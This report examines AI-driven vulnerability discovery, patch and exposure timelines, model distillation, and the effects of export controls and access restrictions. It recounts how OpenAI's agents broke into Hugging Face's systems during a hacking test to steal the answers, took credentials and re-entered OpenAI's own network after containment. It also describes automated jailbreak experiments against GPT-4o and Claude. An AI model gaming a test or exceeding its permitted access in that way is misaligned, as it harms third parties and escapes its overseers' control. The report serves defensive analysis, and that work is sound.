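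A defender who finds a flaw first keeps the advantage only while nobody else can find it. Open-source projects usually keep a new flaw secret while they prepare a patch. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found such a flaw before the patch was public, with only a rough idea of what it was about. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that even a vague rumour can be enough for others to find a flaw before it is fixed.

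The flaws that AI tools have found don't yet seem unusually dangerous. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 1,061 of them and found evidence that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. For all software flaws, the number newly exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published. Defenders may have repaired many of the AI-found flaws in time, but many were recent, and attackers may still use them.

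### Repairing them

Repair has been much slower than discovery. By late May, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and got 6%, or 97 out of 1,596. Its comparison of those 97 repairs with the 10,000 flaws found by Glasswing partners is misleading, because the partners' flaws came from a separate effort and Anthropic did not publish how many of them had been repaired.

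These percentages were bound to be low, because most of the reports were only weeks old and software companies and researchers generally allow 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic reports that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so the eventual figure will probably be higher.

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and they were already dealing with many worthless AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can fix their own code faster because they do not have to persuade anyone else to accept a repair. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

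Once a patch exists, everyone who runs the software still has to install it. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, found that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38%. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, which makes it harder to decide what to patch first, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The data predates the recent surge in AI bug-finding, which will probably give organisations even more flaws to patch.

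The credit-rating company Moody's found that known exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to patch (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). That is twice Verizon's figure, though differences in method or in the organisations studied could explain much of the gap. On either estimate, the typical repair takes more than a month.

### How soon attackers strike

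Attackers have become much faster. The average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw, as tracked by Google's Mandiant, fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out. Most of the fall came before AI models could help much with exploits, so AI did not cause that part, but it may now be speeding up attacks that follow a patch.

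The average can be minus 7 days even when most patches come out before attackers exploit the flaws. For example, if attackers exploit three flaws 1, 2 and 5 days after the patch and a fourth 36 days before it, the average is minus 7.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) studied 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. About 61% had been public for more than a month when the evidence appeared, and 30% for more than a year. An organisation that installed every patch within a month would therefore have been patched before the first known attack in most cases.

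The security company Rapid7 gives a more alarming figure for the third quarter of 2026, when nearly three quarters of exploitation began within seven days of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The two companies may be counting different flaws. In its annual report, Rapid7 (2026) counted newly disclosed flaws of high severity and found that the number attackers had exploited rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. If its quarterly figure also covers only new flaws, it leaves out the old ones that make up most of VulnCheck's list. Attacks may also have sped up over the summer. Both companies sell products that help customers decide what to patch, but VulnCheck's finding is less useful for selling them because it gives customers less reason to panic.

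### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a flaw that an organisation has not yet repaired:

exposure window = patch time − exploit time

Both times run from the day the flaw becomes public. If the result is negative, the organisation patched before anyone attacked.

An attack in 2026 shows how quickly AI agents can exploit flaws in practice. On 31 August, a single operator set a few hundred agents to work on a print-management program, using two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model, took less than four hours to go from an empty workspace to a first break-in. The next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The threat-intelligence firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes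 the attack. It was written for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in security companies and so has an interest in demand for new defences.

An organisation that patched in 43 days, Verizon's median, would have been exposed for 39 days (43 − 4). The table compares this with other combinations of the published figures.

| Exploit time | Patch time | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
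| 63 days (Mandiant's average for 2018) | 43 days | −20 days |
| 4 days (print-management attack) | 43 days | 39 days |
| 4 days (print-management attack) | 87 days | 83 days |
| −7 days (Mandiant's average for 2025) | 43 days | 50 days |

These windows are approximate, because the sources start counting from slightly different events and the table combines averages with medians. In the second row, the window would have been only four days longer if the attackers had struck on the day of publication, but more than three weeks shorter if the organisation had patched in half the time. AI can save attackers little more time, at least for flaws like these. How long organisations stay exposed now depends mostly on how quickly they install repairs.

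Patching cannot shorten the part of the window before a patch exists. The print-management attack also shows that a short average window would not be enough, because an attacker can still exploit those who patch late. Each of the 395 victims had to patch within four days to be safe.

### Equipment that cannot be patched quickly

Some organisations have good reasons to patch slowly. A hospital cannot restart a scanner while patients are waiting for it, and it may have to wait for the manufacturer to test an update on that particular machine. Power and water companies keep control equipment for decades and can often stop it only during planned maintenance. A failed update there could do more immediate harm than the flaw it was meant to fix. Some manufacturers have stopped supporting old equipment or gone out of business, so flaws in that equipment will never be patched.

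Small organisations lack the staff time to patch quickly. A school may have one technician for all its computers, who cannot always install an urgent patch within four days.

Routers and the devices that connect remote workers are also hard to monitor, because they usually cannot run the security software that protects ordinary computers and they store few records for an investigator to examine. Chinese and other espionage groups have long favoured such devices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that one kind of malware stayed on them for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. By the time such an organisation finds the intruder, it can no longer learn how they got in.

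When a machine can't be patched, its owner can still disconnect it from the internet, restrict which other machines it can reach, or put a monitored device in front of it. These measures also take staff and planning, but they don't depend on the manufacturer.

### Noticing an intruder

Organisations are getting better at spotting intrusions themselves. In 2025 they found the first evidence internally in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% a year earlier. But intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11. In cases of espionage and of North Koreans posing as remote IT workers, the median was 122 days.

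Even detecting an intrusion within 14 days is too slow to stop an AI attacker that needs only hours to take what it wants. But a spy who wants lasting access loses most of the benefit if the target notices after two weeks. AI therefore puts more pressure on defenders to speed up the detection of theft and sabotage than of long-term spying.

AI attackers also tend to be noisy, which makes them easier to detect, but this may not last. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in its November assessment for Congress, describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malware against different security products and look for ways to avoid detection. GAO also found that AI lets defenders search large amounts of network data quickly, but that they face high costs, a shortage of AI skills and unreliable data.

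### Hugging Face as a defender

The most detailed public record of a defence against AI agents comes from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while taking a hacking test, apparently to steal the answers. The agents were active from early on Thursday 9 July to the afternoon of Monday 13 July, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

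The agents spent two days on reconnaissance, were quiet for a day and then became very active, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a reprint of a story from The Register. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, writes in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that Hugging Face's monitoring picked up the early probes, but each was too minor to trigger an alarm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company finally detected the agents when the language model it uses to sort security alerts connected several weak signals.

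The company then closed the flaws, removed the agents from its systems and replaced the credentials they had taken. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The agents had left code from the hacking test on many machines, and staff could not reliably tell it from rootkits (malware that hides an intruder's presence), so they rebuilt from a clean copy wherever they had any doubt.

Hugging Face did all this without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI (2026) confirms that containment had already begun when the two companies made contact. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that its agents were behind the break-in.

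The detection came too late to stop the agents from reaching part of their goal. In less than 13 hours, they had gained administrative control of several clusters of machines and opened five datasets that seem connected to the test. But they read no other customer content, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed the response.

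Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the attacking agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed. The agents repeated steps that had already worked, filled logs with incoherent text and left behind keys to files they had encrypted. The keys made the investigation easier, but the clutter made it harder to work out what had been damaged. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack, and estimates that this took hours instead of days.

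OpenAI did less well at controlling the same agents on its own network. The agents first took over its Artifactory server on 26 June. OpenAI intervened on 4 July, after their activity had caused an outage. It cancelled the stolen credentials and patched the flaw, but later that month the agents got in again through another previously unknown flaw.

Few organisations could match Hugging Face's response, because it is an AI company with its own experts and computing hardware. Its attackers were also not trying to do damage, and they issued every destructive command to its cloud services in a mode that only simulated the result. A state's saboteurs would not be so careful, and its spies would try harder to stay hidden.

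The post-mortem recommends planting fake credentials and decoy machines, because current models have trouble telling them from real ones. An employee has no reason to use fake credentials, so any attempt to use them strongly suggests an intruder. Decoys are also cheap, which makes them one of the few defences a small organisation could copy.

### Why an American company turned to GLM-5.2

Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

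The episode quickly entered the argument over American safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models readily handle. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that defenders in the middle of an attack cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue's business depends on open models. In its own disclosure, the company was more cautious and stated that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

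The incident supports a narrower change, approving defenders before they need help. Anthropic already had a programme that lifts some safeguards for security professionals, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to a similar one after the attack. Applying during an intrusion would take too long. Lee recommends that every organisation test a capable open-weight model in advance. A related option, one of 16 in GAO's list, is to have a rule-based or manual fallback for critical security work in case an AI system fails or becomes unavailable.

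Another of GAO's options would require a person to authorise consequential defensive actions before an AI system takes them. Waiting for approval slows the response. A reasonable compromise would let the system isolate a single machine or suspend one account by itself, since a person can easily undo either, but require approval for anything larger.

For states, the week of uncertainty about the attacker matters as much as the refusals. The noise and speed of the attack showed that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was or whether anyone had ordered the attack. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) notes the irony that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped to defend it. The security expert Bruce Schneier observed that the break-in would have caused an international crisis if the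 attacking model had come from a Chinese company.

### Whether attackers gain first

Many people who expect AI to make software safer in the long run still think attackers will benefit first. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a defender has to confirm it, write and test a repair, send it to every user and wait for them to install it. Anthropic makes a version of this argument and warns of an interim period in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

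Events since the summer give it some support. In October two serious flaws in the web language PHP leaked before a fix was ready. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure, according to Ezra and Zhang. No patching schedule could have prevented those attempts. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec concludes that organisations should assume attackers will exploit their software and concentrate on limiting the damage (Coker, 2026, *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*).

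Others point out that most attacks still succeed because of ordinary failures. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Even so, a Verizon executive says in the company's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that basic security and sound risk management remain the most effective defence. Kutscher likewise blames the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 on human and systemic failures. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) draws the same lesson, though the Center publishes a widely used list of such measures and has a stake in their reputation.

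Attacks that used AI often fit this view. In a February case that GAO describes, an unskilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices with stolen passwords. The devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Storm-0940's 151,000 password guesses in October all failed, many because the targets locked the accounts.

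However, the evidence for the second view is older. Verizon's and Mandiant's figures describe 2025, before Mythos Preview and the best Chinese open-weight models. VulnCheck's figures are more recent and show no surge in the share of flaws that attackers use, but they stop in June, just before ARTEX appeared. Epoch AI judged in July that the strongest models had so far mainly helped defenders, probably because few attackers could get access to them. It expected more attacks as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if such models became widely available. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newer tests.

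Ordinary security controls probably still stop most attacks, including most of those that use AI. They can also limit the damage from an unknown flaw, because an intruder who gets into one machine may still lack the password for the next. But they work only where organisations have put them in place. Verizon found that only 23% of outside suppliers had fully fixed missing second login checks on their cloud accounts, and that half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions at such suppliers took nearly eight months to correct. AI agents make these gaps more dangerous because they can search for them at thousands of organisations at once.

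### The cost argument at 2026 prices

Withers worried in 2025 that defenders could not afford to run the best models on every system they own. In the earlier example, which used invented prices, doing so for 10,000 systems cost $10 million. AISI's tests in summer 2026 allow a more realistic estimate. A full-length attack run on its simulated network of about 20 machines cost $85 with Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

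A company with 10,000 machines could divide them into 500 groups of 20. One run on each group would cost $42,500 with Opus and about $600 with V4-Pro. Each run looks for one way in rather than every flaw, so a careful company might pay for ten runs per group. With Opus that would cost $425,000, a serious expense but far below $10 million. An attacker could still examine a single group for $85, so the ratio between their bills remains as lopsided as Withers said, but it matters less when the defender can afford the larger bill.

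Withers also expected newer models to keep finding flaws that older ones had missed, and Mozilla's experience with Firefox supports this. Mythos Preview found many flaws that Mozilla's search with Opus 4.6 had missed only two versions earlier, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Defenders will therefore have to pay for new searches as models improve.

The labour of confirming and repairing flaws now costs more than searching for them. Suppose that each serious flaw takes an engineer two days and costs $2,000. The 400 serious flaws that Cloudflare found would then cost $800,000 to fix, about twice as much as the thorough search in the example above. An attacker has no repairs to pay for and needs only one flaw that works. Costs may therefore still favour attackers, but more because of repairs than because of the cost of running the models, which was Withers's concern.

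AI could reduce that expense too, if engineers come to trust the repairs it writes. The 2,100 patches made with Opus 4.7 in three weeks suggest that companies are beginning to trust such repairs to their own code. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have less time to check them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the search for flaws, which will bring many of those volunteers more reports.

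## What restricting access has slowed, on the evidence to December 2026

A restriction has slowed a rival only if the rival would have got further without it. In 2026 the best Chinese models trailed American ones at hacking by roughly four to seven months, and restrictions may have caused all, some or none of that lag. If Chinese developers would have been two months behind even with free access to American models and chips, for example, the restrictions added two to five months.

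*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a similar difficulty for developers, who often struggle to establish a baseline for judging how much danger a new model adds beyond existing tools. Nobody can rerun 2026 without the restrictions, so the best available evidence comes from cases where a restriction affected one skill but not a similar one, or where someone's plans changed soon after a restriction began.

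### Attackers who lose an account

Microsoft and OpenAI closed the accounts of several state hacking groups in early 2024, including Forest Blizzard, which belongs to Russia's GRU. By June 2025 Forest Blizzard was using malware in Ukraine that queried Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. The ban may not have caused the move to Qwen, since a model that no American company can switch off is a natural choice for malware. But the ban did not stop the group from using language models.

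Other cases end too early to show whether losing access slowed the attackers. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 covers the campaign only up to the bans, so it doesn't show what the group used next. OpenAI closed an account that it believes belonged to the operator in Zhuhai, but he was already running his agent on DeepSeek.

Most of the ARTEX installations that researchers examined ran Chinese models, but only one of the reasons the FBI gave for this, the lack of visible safeguards, has much to do with American restrictions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop government testers, but TeamT5 thought the model was too expensive for hackers. If price kept attackers away from K3, it would probably have kept many of them away from Claude and GPT too.

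Some state groups seem to want the best model they can get. GTG-1002 and Slime22 used Claude when cheaper models were available. A restriction that works sets such a group back by the difference between the best American model and the best substitute. The loss is smaller for a group with skilled staff. An analysis in Lawfare, written before Kimi K3 came out, found that open-weight models could not yet run whole campaigns on request but were already speeding up experts' offensive work.

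Customers can also get around the restrictions. American agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that resell access to American models and hide the customer's location. The agencies were writing about AI companies, but an intelligence service could presumably buy from the same sellers.

### How one model copies another

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of a stronger model called the teacher.

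1. The developer collects or generates many questions that call for the skills it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers. For programming questions, it can run the code and keep only what works.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.
5. It tests the student and writes more questions on the subjects where it is still weak.

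In the fourth step, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token after seeing the question and the answer so far. A token the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave 90% adds only 0.1. Training to reduce this loss over billions of tokens pushes the student towards answering as the teacher would.

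The developer needs only ordinary customer access to the teacher, not its parameters. But the student can learn only from answers the teacher produced. If filters block a subject, the developer gets no examples of it and has to find them elsewhere or train the skill another way.

### The agencies' warning in September

In April, the White House accused groups, most of them Chinese, of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a much more detailed warning that named six companies. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The table combines CyberScoop's account with The Next Web's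 *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | What the agencies say it did |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Drew on 18 American models, including Fable 5, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Copied from Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extracted written reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
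| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not say that it ordered them. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development. The agencies belong to a government that was trying to limit Chinese access, but there is also evidence from Chinese sources. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output for training. It also notes that distillation is not illegal and that developers elsewhere use it too.

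It is much less clear how far the Chinese companies would have got without copying. In a statement quoted by Just Security, CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch called copying "part of the reason" for their rapid progress. The agencies pointed out that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it obtained by distillation. Neither Alperovitch nor the agencies said how much of a model's ability came from copying, so their statements don't show how much ability a perfect ban would have taken away.

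Blocking the practice is difficult. The agencies reported that when a provider closed one route, the operators switched automatically to another. The agencies advised providers to consider secretly giving suspected copiers slightly altered answers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and never find out.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted in May that Washington's plans would worry Chinese laboratories. By the autumn the American companies' own measures seemed to be having some effect. In October Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which limited one way of extracting its models' reasoning, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A month later, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had missed its November target for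 GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

This is the best evidence so far that limits on copying have slowed a Chinese developer, because it compares a company's plan with what happened. But the explanation comes from one anonymous person, and a company that is running late may prefer to blame its rivals' safeguards rather than its own engineers. The delay had lasted only weeks when the story appeared. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

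Moonshot began to distil Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which also relies on Reuters. Moonshot may lose some hacking ability from the switch, since earlier Google and Meta models had scored zero on Irregular's attack scenarios, but it may lose very little in general programming and reasoning. One company's safeguards are therefore much less effective if its competitors do not match them.

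### Whether filters kept Kimi K3 weak at hacking

If filters keep material about hacking out of the copied answers, distilled models should be noticeably worse at hacking than at other tasks. The Decoder suggested this as the reason Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but could not complete any Chrome exploits in the government test. The skills CyberScoop lists among Moonshot's targets include coding, data analysis and computer vision, but not hacking.

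GLM-5.2 is evidence against this explanation. The agencies accuse its developer, too, of copying from American models, so the same filters should have made it lag further in hacking than in general ability. But CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of a model four months older, and its general ability similar to that of a model about six months older. The two-month difference is small given the uncertainty in such ratings, but it is in the opposite direction to the one expected.

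CAISI's individual scores offer a closer test. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. There is no security reason to block that, and CAISI keeps the test private, so models cannot have trained on the questions.

| Test | Skill | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Writing exploits | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
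| PortBench | Rewriting programs | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing known software bugs | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5 on both hacking tests and also on PortBench. It came close on the older public tests, where all three models score highly. A general weakness on difficult, unfamiliar work is a simpler explanation for its hacking scores than a filter. Scores on different tests are not strictly comparable, but these show no sign of a special weakness in hacking.

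K3 could differ from GLM-5.2 because the accusations against Moonshot include copying from Fable 5, which had particularly strict filters. But K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both ExploitBench and TLO, so it was not weak at hacking by the standards of Chinese models. Its overall hacking rating also rested on ExploitBench alone, so a gap in exploit-writing would look like a gap in hacking generally.

Filters may have kept some exploit-writing ability out of Chinese models for a time. If so, a developer could make up the gap without a teacher model, much as Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 through practice. A proper test of the filters would train two student models on the same teacher, one on its filtered answers and one on all its answers, and compare them. Until someone publishes such a test, the filters remain a possible partial cause of K3's result.

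### Computing power

Export controls on chips are meant to slow the training of future models. They don't stop anyone from using existing models. A government could keep either chip controls or limits on model access while lifting the other, so the effects of each need separate evidence.

Chinese companies have partly avoided the controls by renting American chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has also accused K3's developer, Moonshot, of having access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips. If these accounts are right, K3 is weak evidence of what a Chinese developer can do with domestic chips, and earlier controls slowed Moonshot less than their text suggests.

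A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route. According to Cornelißen, anyone who ships American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 such chips to run K3, so 750 could run roughly eleven copies of the model. That is plenty for a hacking operation but very little for training a successor.

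People familiar with the companies told Reuters that the chip rule could delay new models. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, thinks the interval could grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its foreign computing. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes Chinese developers under pressure from both the rule and the American companies' measures against copying.

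A longer interval between releases would increase a developer's average lag even if each new model came out no further behind the frontier than before. Suppose a developer's models always come out four months behind the American frontier. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows from four months to ten before the next release and averages seven. If it releases one every twelve months, its lag grows from four months to sixteen and averages ten. China's average lag as a whole would grow by less than those three extra months, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

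These figures are forecasts by insiders, who may have wanted to lower investors' expectations or persuade officials to help. No developer had trained a whole model under the new rule by December. The United States had also both tightened and loosened its controls. In January it made H200-class chips easier for approved Chinese buyers to obtain, so the progress of Chinese models in 2026 does not measure the effect of one constant policy. Chip controls may eventually slow Chinese developers more than any other restriction, because a company can switch from Claude to Gemini in a day but cannot quickly replace thousands of processors. So far, though, the evidence for their effect on hacking ability consists mostly of predictions.

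### The nineteen days in June

The June directive lasted nineteen days, far too short a time to affect the training of a large model from scratch. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days into the directive, so it must have done nearly all the training before the directive began. The release showed that a foreign substitute existed, but it would have happened without the directive.

The directive may have had a small effect on copying. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 37 days later, on 16 July. The shutdown covered 19 of those days. If Moonshot did train K3 on Fable 5's answers, it had about 18 days to collect them before the announcement instead of 37. Nobody has shown that this made K3 any worse.

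There is no reliable count of where Fable 5's users went. The directive showed that a government can force every customer of a closed model to switch overnight, including those it does not want to restrict. Many did not need a Chinese model, because OpenAI's models and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 were still available. The best-documented switch to a Chinese model, Hugging Face's move to GLM-5.2, came after the directive had ended and had a different cause. That move still shows how quickly a capable organisation can change models, and a hostile intelligence service could do the same.

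### The model and the system around it

Riegler and colleagues support their objection to regulating one model at a time with two experiments.

In the first, five copies of a small open model tried to get past the safeguards of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, making 225 attempts on each. An AI judge counted 60.9% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successful. One of the researchers then read every response the judge had counted and looked for content someone could use to do harm. The shares fell to 45.8% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude, because the judge had often scored a neatly structured refusal as a success. Only one person read the responses, but three automated graders also ranked GPT-4o as much more harmful than Claude. A government could therefore restrict a model because of a reported jailbreak that gave the attacker nothing useful.

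The second experiment used a program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities. The same small 1.2-billion-parameter model worked inside a system that included pattern-matching rules, prepared test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors. The system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the hand-built parts, the model pointed to two of the nine vulnerable lines and could not trigger any of the flaws.

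Riegler and colleagues conclude that a danger rating means little unless it includes how much of the result came from the model. They accept that restrictions cause delay, but think the delay applies to particular products and attack methods rather than to hacking ability in general. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, and public frameworks can make cheap models more useful. They also reject the objection that good frameworks take rare expertise, because restrictions are mainly aimed at states and organised criminals, who have that expertise or can hire it.

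The argument about measurement is stronger than the argument about restrictions. The second experiment tested only one model, a small one, on a program for which the researchers had repeatedly adjusted their system. It shows that a framework can account for nearly all of the success on an easy target, but not that it can replace a frontier model on a hard one. AISI's results on Zero Energy suggest that a framework often cannot do this, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 also came from another American company, so its arrival does not show that a rival state could reach the same level as quickly.

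Riegler and colleagues themselves offer a good reason to restrict models. A developer's tests show only what its own framework could get out of a model, and someone with a better framework may get more. A developer that cannot tell how dangerous its model could become therefore has grounds to keep control of it.

### Who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers another weakness of restrictions. Withholding a model delays everyone who can't get the same ability another way. If hostile states find a substitute sooner than ordinary defenders do, the restriction can leave defenders in a worse position against them.

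The paper treats the wait for a substitute as random. Sophisticated adversaries find one at a rate of λ_S per year and defenders at a rate of λ_D, so the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. The chance of finding a substitute in the next month stays the same however long someone has already waited, and one side's luck does not affect the other's. A substitute is either good enough or useless. Commey then compares how long each side has the ability, counting later time for less at a discount rate ρ. The adversaries' advantage under restriction is

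A_S − A_D = (1/ρ) × [λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) − λ_D/(λ_D + ρ)]

This is positive exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. In Commey's illustrative case, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average, defenders wait 1.43 years, and the discount rate is 0.35. The formula gives 0.18 years, so restriction gives adversaries about two months' more use of the ability than defenders.

A related formula gives each group's gain from release. If a model adds usefulness q, releasing it raises a group's expected ability after t years by q × e^(−λt), which is q multiplied by the probability that the group would not otherwise have found a substitute by then. With the average waits used above, and a model equally useful to both groups, release adds 0.50q to the defenders' expected ability after one year and 0.39q to the adversaries'. The adversaries gain more if defenders find substitutes faster than they do, or if the model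 is much more useful for attack than for defence.

None of this proves that release is better. Commey also accounts for unskilled attackers, who have almost no substitutes for a public model and gain the most from it, and for the fact that a public model cannot be recalled. The paper compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. The share for permanent control rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the range of assumptions and fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed it.

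The result depends on λ_S and λ_D, which nobody has measured. Commey warns against estimating them from the lag between Chinese and American releases, because a spy may get access before a Chinese model appears, and a small hospital may be unable to run a model it can download for free. Much of Commey's comparison concerns whether to publish a model's weights, whereas the June directive restricted access to a hosted model, but the reasoning about who has to wait applies to both.

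For early access, Commey calculates the chance that a defender finishes its protective work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The table applies this model to the two head starts of 2026 and to a full year. The calculation assumes adversaries need six months on average to find a substitute. A defender that takes two months on average is close to Verizon's median of 43 days, which corresponds to an average of 62 days in this model.

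| Head start | Defender needs 2 months on average | Defender needs 6 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days (GPT-5.6) | 17% | 6% |
| 9 weeks (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 56% | 25% |
| 1 year | 75% | 49% |

The second row is somewhat pessimistic, because Fable 5's safeguards continued to block most hacking work after its public release. Even an unlimited head start would help the slower defender at most half the time, because in the other half the adversary finds a substitute first. Faster repairs can therefore do more good than a longer restriction.

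### What a few months are worth

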